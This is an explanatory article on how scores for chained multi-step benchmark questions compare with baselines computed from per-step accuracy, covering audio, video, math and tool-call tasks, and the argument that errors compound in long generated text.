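Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored highest of the models given the audio, with 74.6% on the ordinary questions and 29.0% on the chains. The table shows the five closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Each model's predicted score is the product of its accuracies on the first, second and third questions, as if they were independent.

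| Model | Ordinary questions | Chain questions marked separately | Predicted chain score | Actual chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6% | 45.6% | 26.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 43.1% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 41.9% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1% | 37.9% | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3% | 37.6% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, harder questions account for about 29 points of the drop and first-error scoring for about 17. Harder questions also account for more of the drop than first-error scoring does for the other models, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, where each accounts for about 19 points.

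The multiplication rule predicts scores on this test to within 2.4 points, which is odd because the later questions are supposed to depend on the first. If a model had to find the bark before it could say what the speakers were discussing, its correct answers would cluster in the same chains and it would score well above the prediction.

Huang and colleagues checked this directly. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on the second question was 48.1% when the first answer was right and 44.9% when it was wrong. They conclude that models answer the later questions about as much by guessing as by finding the altered passage.

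The 3-point difference probably understates how much finding the passage helps, because many right answers to the first question were lucky. The models averaged about 38% on it. Under the "know or guess" model, a test-taker with that score knows about 18% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly, so more than half of the passages counted as found were guesses. Allowing for this raises the difference to about 7 points, which is still small. The models probably reached the remaining right answers by using what they had heard elsewhere in the recording, rather than purely by guessing, because an accuracy of 44.9% is well above anything GPT-5.4 achieved without the audio.

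Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 13 points higher on the second question after a right first answer than after a wrong one, and its chain score exceeded the prediction by the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.6 points lower after a right first answer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of guessing. However, with 360 chains, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

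Other results support the claim that the chains mainly test whether a model can locate a passage. A transcript of the speech raised GPT-5.4's score on the ordinary questions from 40.9% to 59.7%, but its chain score only from 10.4% to 12.6%. A detailed written description that included the alterations raised the chain score to 61.4%. First-error scoring also makes the chain score depend mostly on the question about location. When the researchers silenced or muffled a passage, the five models found it only 32.8% of the time. Their chain score was lowest on these recordings (19.2%), even though they did better on the third question (42.5%) than after the other alterations.

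### Scores below the floor

Two open models scored below the 10.9% floor. Audio Flamingo Next got 5.7% and Voxtral-Small got 7.3%, which are 4.7 and 3.2 standard errors below the floor. Bad luck probably doesn't explain scores this low, even allowing for the 15 model configurations in the study.

A right first answer is always worth a third of the credit, so a chain score of 5.7% means that Audio Flamingo Next got at most 17.1% of the first questions right. If it guessed randomly on the later questions, it got about 13% of the first ones right. Random guessing would get 25%, so something was steering the model towards wrong options. For Voxtral-Small, the upper limit is 21.9%, and the estimate assuming later guesses is 17%.

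The cause is unclear. Formatting errors probably don't fully explain it, because both models scored about 40% on the ordinary questions, which use the same answer format. Missing audio may also play a part. Voxtral-Small can take only 40 minutes of audio and Audio Flamingo Next only 30, so the researchers cut longer recordings short. If the last bark is cut, a model might choose the option whose count is one too low. This fits Voxtral-Small's scores of 12.5% on recordings under 30 minutes and 4.7% on longer ones, but not Audio Flamingo Next's 5.3% on recordings that weren't cut.

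Audio Flamingo Next's chain score rose from 5.7% to 10.6% when it reasoned before answering, but random guessing would also score 10.6%. Reasoning may have stopped the model from choosing misleading options without helping it find the correct answers.

A chance-level score can also hide systematic behavior. Voxtral-Mini averaged 11.1%, almost exactly the guesser's score, but it scored 5.6% on short recordings, 9.4% on medium ones and 18.3% on long ones. About 95% of guessers would score between 7% and 15% on each group of 120 chains, so the short and long scores both fall outside that range. The long recordings run more than an hour, and Voxtral-Mini processed only the first 40 minutes of each, so better comprehension of the audio is unlikely to explain the 18.3%.

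### Four questions about a video

*Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has four questions about each of 800 videos, with eight options per question, so the chance score on a single question is 12.5%. The score for each group of four depends on the group's type. According to the *Video-MME-v2* page of EvalScope, a software tool for running benchmarks, there are 2,076 "consistency" questions and 1,124 "coherence" questions, which make 519 and 281 groups respectively.

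A consistency group has four questions that test one skill in different ways. In a group about counting, the questions may ask for the number of players in one frame, the number of times an action occurs and the number of segments in the whole video. A model that gets N of the four questions right scores (N/4)², so one right answer gives 6.25%, two give 25%, three give 56.25% and four give 100%.

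The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. If a responder gets each question right with probability p, the share of right answers in a group has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/4. The expected score is therefore

p² + p(1 − p)/4.

For a guesser with p = 1/8, this is 4/256 + 7/256, or 4.3%.

The questions in a coherence group follow an argument step by step. MME-Benchmarks' *Video-MME-v2*, the description published with the data, gives the example of a shell game, with questions about whether there is a ball under any shell, where it is at the end, where it was after the first swap and where it started. These groups use first-error scoring, which counts only the correct answers before the first mistake.

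The paper does not specify how the length of the run becomes a score. If each answer in the run earns a quarter of the credit, a guesser expects

(1/4) × (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + 1/4096) = 3.6%.

But the project page by Video-MME, the team behind the benchmark, describes the rule as coming "on top of non-linear scoring", and MME-Benchmarks lists non-linear scoring for every group. This suggests that a run of L answers scores (L/4)². As the run grows from 0 to 4, its square grows by 1, 3, 5 and 7, so a guesser expects

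(1/16) × (1/8 + 3/64 + 5/512 + 7/4096) = 1.1%.

The squared version fits the developers' wording better, but the linear one remains possible, so both appear below.

The floor is slightly higher in both cases because some questions have fewer than eight options. In the released *Video MME v2* questions, five of the 16 coherence groups for the first 25 videos begin with a three-option question, such as whether cookies appear in the video. Guessing on such a group earns an average of 9.5% with linear credit and 3.1% with squared credit. Piercy and colleagues gave the chance score for the whole benchmark as 12.8%, which implies about 45 three-option questions if all the others have eight options. If each of those 45 begins a coherence group, the average floor across all coherence groups is about 4.5% with linear credit or 1.5% with squared credit.

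Some coherence groups aren't simple chains either. In four of those 16, two questions are parallel steps, such as two measurements needed to find an area, so a mistake on one needn't undermine the other. It is unclear whether the scoring rule accounts for this.

### A baseline calculated from accuracy

The table compares some of the published scores with the fixed-accuracy baseline for each scoring rule. The baselines are not in the paper, but are calculated by using each test-taker's average accuracy over all 3,200 questions as the probability of getting any question right. All the scores are for videos with subtitles or sound.

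| Test-taker | Accuracy | Consistency: baseline | Consistency: actual | First-error: linear baseline | First-error: squared baseline | First-error: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 39.4% | 29.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.1% | 43.3% | 44.9% | 33.8% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-Think | 55.9% | 37.4% | 39.0% | 28.6% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
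| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1% | 37.4% | 28.3% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 9.0% |

Over all 800 groups, human experts scored 90.7% and Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, scored 49.4%. The scoring rules make this gap look larger, at 41.3 points on the group score compared with 28.8 points in accuracy. The human score may also be too high, because the experts belonged to the team that checked the questions for errors. GPT-5's score may be too low, because it was given only 50 frames from each video.

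These results date from spring 2026, and newer models have beaten some of them. In Piercy and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 68.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.1% for Gemini-3-Pro here. That study used a different set-up and did not use the group scores. A fixed-accuracy responder at 68.2% would score 51.9% on the consistency groups.

The same formula can give a more realistic floor than blind guessing. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 26.7% of the questions right without seeing the videos. A responder with that accuracy would score 12.0% on the consistency groups, almost three times the 4.3% expected from blind guessing. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 9.9%, between these two floors, so that score is weak evidence that the model understood the videos.

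### Inconsistency or arithmetic

Fu and colleagues interpret the drop from 66.1% to 49.4% as evidence that even the best models "often fail to consistently answer all correlated questions". Models do often miss at least one of the four questions. But a test-taker with 66.1% accuracy and independent errors would get all four right only 19% of the time, so a drop this large does not require any particular problem with consistency.

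On the consistency groups, the baseline accounts for the whole drop. It predicts 49.3% for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored slightly higher. The other models in the table scored within 1.6 points of their baselines, and the human experts scored within half a point of theirs.

The paper also divides each model's group score by its accuracy and treats the result as a measure of robustness. This ratio is about 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. But dividing the consistency baseline by p gives (1 + 3p)/4, which rises with accuracy and equals 75% and 43% at the two models' accuracies. Their actual ratios on the consistency groups alone are 77% and 41%, so the weaker model's low ratio is roughly what its accuracy implies and adds little evidence of a separate weakness.

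The models are still inconsistent in one sense. If each group tested a single skill that a model either had or lacked, the model would get all four questions right or all four wrong. A model with 66.1% accuracy would then also score 66.1% on the consistency groups. Gemini-3-Pro's 50.8% is about 9% of the way from the independent baseline to that extreme, and GPT-5's score is about 2% of the way. So success on one question in a group seems to be a poor predictor of success on the others. This may mean that the models' skills are patchy, as the researchers believe, or that the questions in a group have less in common than their labels suggest. Human experts weren't much different, at about 12% of the way.

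These small differences depend on an approximation, because the published accuracy combines both types of group and the consistency questions may be slightly easier or harder than the rest. If Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy were 67.3% on the consistency groups and 63.9% on the coherence groups, its average would still be 66.1%, but its baseline would rise to 50.8% and the difference would disappear. The baseline and score match closely enough to show that the drop needs no special explanation, but the match can't show whether errors cluster a little or not at all.

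### Why first-error scores beat the baseline

The first-error scores fit the baselines much less well. Gemini-3-Pro scored 47.0%, against baselines of 39.4% with linear credit and 29.7% with squared credit. GPT-5 beat the linear baseline by 8 points and Qwen3.5-397B-Think beat it by 11. If first-error scoring were exposing breakdowns in chains of reasoning, these models should have scored below the baseline.

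One reason is that the questions get harder. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy in the coherence groups falls steadily from the first question to the fourth, as they intended, while it stays roughly level in the consistency groups. Putting easy questions first raises a first-error score because fewer test-takers fail at the start. Suppose a model has accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60% and 54% on the four questions, for an average of 66%, and its errors are independent. With linear credit, it scores

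(1/4) × (0.80 + 0.56 + 0.336 + 0.181) = 46.9%,

which is almost exactly Gemini-3-Pro's score. If the same questions came in the opposite order, it would score 31.8%. The accuracies in this example are invented, but they show that the order could explain the whole excess if credit is linear. With squared credit, they give only 33.9%, and right answers would also have to cluster in the same groups to produce 47.0%.

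LongAudioSpan has the opposite arrangement for most of the closed models, because its first question, about location, is one of the hardest. This is another reason not to compare first-error scores across benchmarks, even when they have the same number of questions and options.

The decline in accuracy doesn't show that early mistakes cause later ones. Fu and colleagues also attribute part of the decline across the benchmark's three levels of difficulty to errors that spread from the lower levels. Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.0% on gathering information, 50.0% on following events over time and 40.6% on complex reasoning. Harder questions would produce the same pattern even if no errors spread. Researchers could test for spreading errors by comparing a model's accuracy on later questions after right and wrong earlier answers, as Huang and colleagues did for audio.

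First-error scores may still measure something that accuracy doesn't. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash had similar accuracies (60.5% and 61.1%) but scored 42.5% and 38.2% on the coherence groups. With only 281 groups, though, the 4.3-point gap could be due to chance.

### Mixed difficulty

Differences in difficulty between groups also raise these scores, as they do when a test repeats the same question. Suppose a model has 100% accuracy in half the groups and 50% in the other half, for an average of 75%. It gets all four questions right in every easy group and in 0.5^4, or 6%, of the hard ones, which is 53% of groups overall. A model with 75% accuracy on every question would get all four right in only 0.75^4, or 32%, of groups.

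| Scoring rule | 75% accuracy in every group | 100% in half the groups, 50% in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Consistency rule, (N/4)² | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| First-error, linear | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| First-error, squared | 42.3% | 57.2% |
| All four correct | 31.6% | 53.1% |

Two questions are enough to show why. The chance of getting both right is p², and the average of p² across groups equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. In this example, the average of p² is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5%. The square of the average is 56.25%, and the variance is the remaining 6.25 points.

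The effect is smallest for the consistency rule because it gives some credit for any right answer. This may partly explain why models stayed so close to the baseline on the consistency groups but beat it on the coherence groups.

Differences in difficulty within a group have the opposite effect, lowering the success rate below p^n, just as a single hard step does in a chain. A real benchmark has both kinds of variation, and their effects partly cancel. A close match to a fixed-accuracy baseline therefore doesn't prove that every question is equally hard or that errors are independent. Reporting accuracy for each position in the group would remove one source of doubt, because researchers could multiply those accuracies instead of using a single average.

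## A running sum compared with a constant 99% accuracy

The shortest chain has two steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined grade-school math problems into 1,200 pairs, using the answer to the first problem, X, as a number in the second. If the first answer is 6, the second problem may ask about a locker with a volume of X cubic inches. A model with the wrong X will almost certainly get the second problem wrong too.

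If a model solves the first problems in the pairs at rate S1 and the second at rate S2 when it sees them separately, Hosseini and colleagues expect it to solve S1 × S2 of the pairs. A model that scores 90% on each set should therefore solve 81% of the pairs. They call the difference between the actual score and this product the reasoning gap. Most models scored below the product. In four model families, the gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper model as for the more expensive one, although the two scored similarly on single problems.

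The product is a fair expectation here even though some problems are harder than others. Differences in difficulty would raise the success rate above the product only if hard problems tended to be paired with each other. The researchers paired problems by the size of their answers, which probably has little to do with difficulty.

Memorized test questions were not a major cause of the shortfall, since models did about as well on problems with altered numbers as on the originals. Some models got the first problem wrong more often when a second one followed it, and some that had solved the first problem then missed the second more often than when it stood alone. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the difficulty with the second came from having to use the first problem's answer.

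### Other ways to measure the gap

Later studies define the gap differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 61 models on questions that combine a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation. One question lists the tools in a garage and asks how many belong in a weatherproof cabinet for electrical items. The researchers counted how often a model got both steps right when given them separately, then subtracted its accuracy on the combined question. Unlike S1 × S2, this count accounts for any tendency for both steps to be hard in the same question.

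The two definitions give nearly the same result on this test. Llama 3.3 70B got 93.9% of the first steps and 96.1% of the second steps right, for a product of 90.2%, and it got both right on 90.0% of questions. It scored 73.3% on the combined questions. The median model scored 42% on the combined questions, although it could solve both steps separately nearly 75% of the time. People without special training showed no such drop, scoring 78.9% on both steps separately and 82.8% on the combined questions.

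Part of the models' gap may come from failing to identify both steps in the combined question. The separate common-sense question asks which tools are electrical items, while the combined question asks only for a number.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a composition gap much more strictly. A model shows the gap on a problem if it solves each intermediate step on its own at least once in eight attempts, but never solves the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and all their answers. The six models tested showed this gap on 33% to 48% of 354 mathematics problems, or 24% to 37% after problems with suspected grading errors were removed.

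Multiplying step accuracies can't explain these failures, because the model has the intermediate answers. But it still has to do the last step, which the researchers never tested alone because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A hard last step would therefore look like a failure to combine the others. The researchers also selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed despite solving their parts, so the percentages don't apply to mathematics problems in general.

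### A task with nothing to plan

A model can fail such problems because it doesn't know a fact, chooses the wrong approach or makes a slip along the way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that a model can fail only by making slips. The prompt supplies all the knowledge in a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The user supplies the plan by naming a word at every turn, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right replies to those three words are 88, 57 and −7.

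The researchers ran 100 sequences with each of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The researchers then plotted the share of sequences still free of mistakes after each turn and added a dotted line for a hypothetical model with a constant step accuracy of 0.99.

That line is a fixed-accuracy baseline. It is at 86% after 15 turns and, by the horizon-length formula, takes 69 turns to fall below 50%. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 0.5^(1/15), or about 0.955, gives 50% after 15 turns, so Qwen3-32B made mistakes at least four and a half times as often as a model with 99% accuracy would. With 100 sequences, a model with 99% accuracy would typically land within 3 or 4 points of 86%, so chance can't explain the difference.

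Near-perfect accuracy on the first turn is a poor estimate of p for the rest of the chain, because the total starts at zero. The first turn therefore requires only a lookup, while every later turn requires a lookup and an addition. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

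Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Their advantage was hard to see on the first turn, when nearly all the models had close to 100% accuracy, but it grew as the sequences went on.

### Planted errors

Accuracy on individual turns also declined over time. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake isn't counted twice. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models might get worse as the conversation gets longer, or they might get worse when it contains their own mistakes.

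To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length has some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

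Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose. This is possibly because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

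However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so early, because a run that is still flawless has no earlier mistakes to affect the model. The effect matters when a task can be completed despite some errors, because it makes a model more likely to make another mistake after the first.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the planted history was entirely right or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train such models with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned from scratch at each turn, and its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers.

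Other remedies were more limited. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps, without this kind of training, still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Asking models to check their previous total helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the available context and introduced new errors. Showing models just the most recent turns worked well, but only because the last total is all this task needs from earlier turns.

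Later studies suggest that reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5 was much more robust, and its results on four small sets of problems ranged from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss. On most of the tests, telling models that the solution was wrong did not restore their scores.

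The two findings are compatible because a model can imitate the whole line of argument in a wrong solution to the current problem, but has little to imitate in a wrong total from an earlier turn. Cheng and colleagues found that models' new solutions to a number puzzle resembled the wrong one in structure. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answering graduate-level science questions often repeated wrong options that the researchers had picked at random and placed in the conversation. The models did this more as the number of mistakes grew.

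It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning matters when an agent uses websites or other software. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence from planted histories involves no outside environment. A real agent's mistake may leave behind damage, such as a corrupted file, as well as a record in the agent's history, and deleting the record can then make matters worse.

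### Small gains near 100%

Reasoning also lets a model handle many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words all at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words. The table shows the 2025 results for four reasoning models. The last two columns are calculated from the multiplication rule, assuming every step has the same accuracy.

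| Model | Steps at 80% success | Equivalent step accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would differ by less than 0.2 points on an ordinary benchmark of single steps, but on this task GPT-5's lists were 18 times as long. The paper takes its title from this optimistic reading of the multiplication rule, in which benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task that a model can complete grows quickly.

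For p close to 1, a small gain Δp in step accuracy lengthens the 50% horizon by about

ln(2) × Δp/(1 − p)².

Because of the squared term, the same gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon far more when accuracy is already high. Adding 0.1 percentage points lengthens it by less than a tenth of a step at 90%, by about 8 steps at 99% and by about 350 steps at 99.8%. Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate.

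The formula leaves out how hard it is to halve the error rate. If each halving is much harder than the last, returns may diminish after all. The formula also assumes constant accuracy, but accuracy was not constant in the running-sum experiment. The single-turn results are limited too, because a model can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel rather than one step at a time. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which is more sequential, and found a similar pattern. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but all of them could multiply substantially more with it.

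In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks in which an agent types commands to configure real software. Most tasks have six segments that depend on one another, and a run ends at the first segment the agent fails. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%.

The average pass rate per segment was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Multiplied over six segments, these rates give overall success rates of 46% and 16%, close to the measured 47% and 16%. They match because each average is the geometric mean of the pass rates among runs that reached each segment, and the product of those rates is the overall success rate by definition. The match is therefore not evidence that segments are independent or equally hard. A small gain per segment can greatly raise overall success. If Claude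 Sonnet 5.5 halved its failures per segment, its pass rate would rise to 0.94 and its success over six segments to 69%.

Stronger models also do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code that simulates a 3D world, scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on sequences of different lengths. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so a chain's success rate depends partly on the software around the model.

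### A chain of 196 tool calls

MD5 is a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 32-character code called a digest. It keeps four large numbers and updates them over 64 rounds, and one wrong digit at any point makes the digest wrong. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, run MD5 with simple tools that did the arithmetic. The model had to call the tools in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next and rearrange them after each round. The chain has 196 calls, with two to start, three per round and two to finish.

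With a step accuracy of 99%, a chain would be flawless 14% of the time, and with 95%, about four times in 100,000. Through one hosting company, the model produced 34 digests, and 21 (62%) were right. Pai and Xian conclude that there is no fundamental barrier to chains of this length. The result is still consistent with the multiplication rule, because a constant step accuracy of 99.75% would also give a flawless chain 62% of the time.

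The 62% success rate excludes 71 runs through the same hosting company that never produced a digest. Some were aborted during development, but others were real failures that looped or stopped early. If all 71 counted as failures, the success rate would be 20% and the equivalent step accuracy 99.2%. The true success rate is probably between 20% and 62%. Through a second hosting company, the same model completed only two runs and got both wrong.

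The errors did not look independent. Seven failed runs skipped the same eight rounds, going straight from round 39 to round 48, which removed 24 calls from each run. The most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. When the researchers replaced the tools with copies of the model that voted on each calculation, the system still found correct digests, and most of its failures came from carrying the numbers wrongly rather than from the arithmetic.

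Success depended most on whether the model still had access to its reasoning from earlier turns. Without it, runs usually broke down within the first 24 calls. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible replies did not help. In the running-sum task, by contrast, the Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning. This may be because the model has to carry only one number, which is in its last reply.

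### A few hard steps

Breaking a chain into separate requests removes the history, and with it any self-conditioning. *LEAD* tested this on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the winning strategy, and each request gave the model only the current position and asked for the next move and the resulting board. This was usually more reliable than asking for the whole solution at once.

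A model given only the current position can't detect an earlier mistake, so any error is final. As the puzzle grew, o4-mini began to fail consistently at a few positions. It usually chose the right move there but copied the board wrongly, dropping one piece from a long row of identical ones. The table shows its success rates. As with the Towers of Hanoi, the voting rule required a lead of three votes. The prediction is based on the 76% success rate at 143 moves and assumes that every move has the same accuracy.

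| Pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Predicted for voting | *LEAD* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | – | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 72% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 76% |

If length were the only problem, success with voting would have fallen only from 76% to 69%. It fell to zero because new hard positions appeared. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces per side, which takes 255 moves, but it solved the one with 16, which takes 288, in 96% of runs. This is even clearer evidence that step accuracy varied, because a constant accuracy could not produce a higher success rate on the longer chain.

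The method in the last column first queries the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards any prediction that conflicts with the move already made, then counts votes for the next move until one option leads by three.

This works because a model can struggle with a position when it starts there but handle it easily when it arrives from earlier ones. At GPT-5.2's hardest position in the 15-piece puzzle, it was right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Correct recent steps can evidently help a model, just as earlier mistakes can hurt it, and splitting the chain into isolated requests removes both effects. With the new method, GPT-5.2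 solved the 15-piece puzzle in all 50 runs.

The method can still fail if all the first answers agree on the same wrong move, because it then never looks ahead. For GPT-5.2's 17-piece puzzle, the researchers had to compare 70 answers per move instead of 17 to make this rare, and the model then succeeded in 80% of runs. The extra reliability also takes many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each solution to o4-mini's 13-piece puzzle took about 7 million tokens, 15 times as many as asking for each move once.

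## The claim that long generated text must go wrong

Language models write one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. If every token is a step that has to go right, a text of 750 words is a chain of about 1,000 steps. From this, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, that such models are "doomed". LeCun supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

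P(correct) = (1 − e)^n,

which falls towards zero as the text grows. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that search for the output that best meets an objective.

The formula is the multiplication rule p^n with p = 1 − e. The table shows how small e must be for a text to have a given chance of being entirely correct.

| Chance that the whole text is correct | Largest e for 1,000 tokens | Largest e for 100,000 tokens |
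|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 949,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 9.9 million |

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole text is correct falls from 37% at 1,000 tokens to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

### What the argument assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), an essay from Stanford, lists the three assumptions behind p^n: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun's Harvard slides did not mention independence, but the slides for his later talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), add "assuming independence of errors". LeCun had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*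 (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

The argument does not require errors to be independent. Let eₜ be the probability that token t takes the text outside the correct set, given that the text was still inside it. The chance that a text of n tokens is correct is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). If every eₜ is at least one in 1,000, this product falls to zero at least as fast as 0.999^n. The decline is much slower if the error rate shrinks as the text goes on. With a rate of 0.1/t at token t, for example, 47% of texts would be correct at 1,000 tokens and 30% at 100,000.

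LeCun's third premise follows from the picture on the slides, which shows a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Once a text leaves the smaller tree, no continuation leads back. But if a text that makes a mistake and then corrects it counts as a correct answer, it never left the smaller tree. The size of e therefore depends on what counts as correct.

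### A related theorem

LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which proves two related results. The first covers tasks that combine n separate uses of one operation, such as multiplying a long number by each digit of another. If each use goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of a right result falls exponentially as n grows, towards a small limit above zero, because wrong parts can happen to combine into the right answer.

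The second covers an operation applied again and again to its own output, and it allows for recovery. Let c be an upper limit on the chance that a step starting from a wrong value arrives at the right one. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c,

and this upper bound settles at c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.01%, long runs can be right at most about 1% of the time. Dziri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that c is far smaller than ε, because they count only recoveries that happen by chance.

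"Faith and Fate" also notes that both of its theorems apply to any solver that is accurate on single steps. That includes a person doing long multiplication on paper, so the theorems don't identify a flaw specific to writing one token at a time. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. These results show errors accumulating in 2023 models, but they don't show that later models can't check their work.

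### Correcting mistakes later

Fridman's reply to LeCun was that a model might correct itself as it writes. A simple model with two states shows how much this could matter. Suppose a text is either on track or off track. At each token, a text that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. The probability xₙ of being on track after n tokens is

xₙ = (1 − e) × xₙ₋₁ + r × (1 − xₙ₋₁).

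This stops changing when departures balance returns, so that e × x = r × (1 − x), which gives x = r/(r + e). A text that starts on track has

xₙ = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − e − r)^n.

With e = 1% and r = 10%, the probability settles at 91% within a few dozen tokens and stays there however long the text becomes. For the same e, LeCun's formula gives 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. The probability settles at 50% if r is 1%, and at 9% if r is 0.1%. Setting r to zero gives LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n. Dziri and colleagues' second result uses the same recursion, with c in place of r, so the disagreement is about the size of the recovery rate.

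The 91% is the chance that the text is on track at a given moment, such as when it states its answer. The chance that it has never gone off track is still (1 − e)^n.

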